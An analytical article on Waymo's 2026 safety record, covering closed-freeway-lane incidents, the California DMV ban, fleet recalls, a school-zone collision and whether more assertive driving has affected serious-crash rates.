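Waymo's cars entered closed lanes or construction zones on freeways at least 24 times between April and November 2026. The first two rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later counts come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
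| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past ramp closure signs | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving, updated the software from 16 June and returned on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Updated the software on 6 November |
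| 9 November | Three more | Halted driverless freeway trips nationwide after California's order |

These updates were all meant to make the cars more careful around closures, but cars entered closed lanes again after each one. Because their aim was more caution, the updates provide little evidence about what happens when a company makes its cars less cautious.

Waymo said the cars in the Phoenix cases did not recognise the closures. It gave two possible causes for the May cases, a failure to recognise the construction zone and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A passenger in one of the May cars told the Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. If merging traffic was the hazard, the car drove towards road workers to avoid other vehicles. It would then have been too cautious about one danger and not cautious enough about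 another, which a single scale from timid to assertive does not describe well.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes similar wording about the autumn cases, which involved "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Again, the main problem seems to be that the cars misread the scene.

Two incidents led the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to act. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, the next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars running a traffic break, in which police hold back all the lanes behind them. Rivers adds that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

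The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that before its cars can return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

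Of the freeway incidents, the traffic break looks most like assertive driving. Going round a slow vehicle is normal, and a car that has learned to go round delivery trucks might try the same with a patrol car. This is a guess, because the DMV's statement and Waymo's reply, as ABC News and Potter report them, do not explain why the car tried to pass. It may not have recognised the patrol cars as police.

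### Hand signals, floods and a child near a school

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy when Rivers wrote. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the other, which followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer but failed to stay stopped after something hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

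The software may have treated losing sight of the officer as the end of the instruction. If so, the fault resembles one in Uber's software, which discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. In that case, the car needed to keep the instruction in memory, and a more cautious planner might have made the same mistake.

A recall in May 2026 is a clearer case of too little caution. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo on a faster road might detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to drive through, and slow down without stopping. The planner responded too weakly to water the car had detected, but this doesn't show that Waymo had made the planner less cautious than before.

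On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off, according to NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001*. The child had minor injuries. The NTSB put the car's speed at 17 mph and found that it braked. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 6.4 metres to stop from 17 mph and 2.8 metres from 10 mph. Many careful drivers would do 17 mph on an ordinary street, but beside double-parked cars outside a school it is reasonable to allow for a child running out.

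### Why the before-and-after record is hard to read

Waymo's fleet grew quickly while its software was changing. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, *Investigation PE25013* (2025) estimated that 2,000 vehicles had the software under investigation. The November 2026 recalls covered more than twice as many. These counts are not exact fleet sizes, but growth on that scale could by itself double the number of incidents.

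The cars also began driving in new places, including freeways, so the incidents in closed freeway lanes may reflect new territory more than new software. Potter reports that by November 2026, Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 15 metropolitan areas. Public attention also changed. NHTSA's first school-bus investigation began with media reports, and Austin's school buses carry cameras that film any vehicle that passes them. After a few widely shared videos, people are more likely to film the next incident and send it to a reporter.

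A company can avoid most of these problems because it rarely updates every car at once. Waymo's school-bus fix took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, and during that time the company could compare updated and older cars on the same streets, in the same traffic and with the same press attention. Outsiders see only the combined results for the fleet. That is why the school-bus filing, which gives the release in which the behaviour first appeared and the component that had changed, is much more informative than the news coverage of assertive driving.

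### Whether assertiveness costs safety

In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins calls the new driving style a "bizarre move" that weakens the main argument for robotaxis, that they are safer than human drivers. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she makes rolling stops herself and dislikes being stuck behind a Waymo that stops fully on an empty street, but that she doesn't entirely trust the car to judge when a rolling stop is safe.

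Waymo argues that hesitation disrupts traffic and creates its own dangers. The crash records partly support this, since drivers have run into automated cars that passed up gaps most people would have taken. A car that takes its turn at a four-way stop is also easier to predict, but the argument doesn't justify unsignalled lane changes or illegal U-turns, because they make a car less predictable.

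There is no sign that Waymo's rate of serious crashes has risen, and this is the published measure most relevant to the critics' fear. Bindley reported in December 2025 that Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles with 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. By November 2026 the company was giving a figure of 95%. If that figure covers the 271 million miles driven up to June 2026, Waymo's record must have been considerably better in the later miles than in the earlier ones. If human drivers would have had one serious crash per million miles (an invented rate that doesn't affect the result), Waymo would have had nine in the first 100 million miles and about 13.6 in all 271 million. That leaves 4.6 for the last 171 million, about 97% fewer than human drivers would have had.

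This comparison is rough because serious crashes are rare, Waymo may have changed its benchmark, and some of the later miles were in new cities. Better perception could also have caused the improvement, with assertiveness slightly reducing it. Still, the overall figure probably wouldn't have improved if the new style had made serious crashes much more common.

The crash rate isn't enough to fully resolve the critics' concerns, because Waymo reported no collisions either when its cars passed school buses in the incidents covered by its first recall or in the incidents involving closed freeway lanes. A fleet can pass many stopped buses before a child steps out in front of one. Measures of hesitation and hard braking would show the benefits of more assertive driving more directly, but companies publish few of them. The nearest substitute is Waymo's count of front-to-rear injury crashes. If the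 older, more hesitant style was causing some of those crashes, the rate should have fallen since 2025, and a breakdown by quarter and software release would show whether it did.
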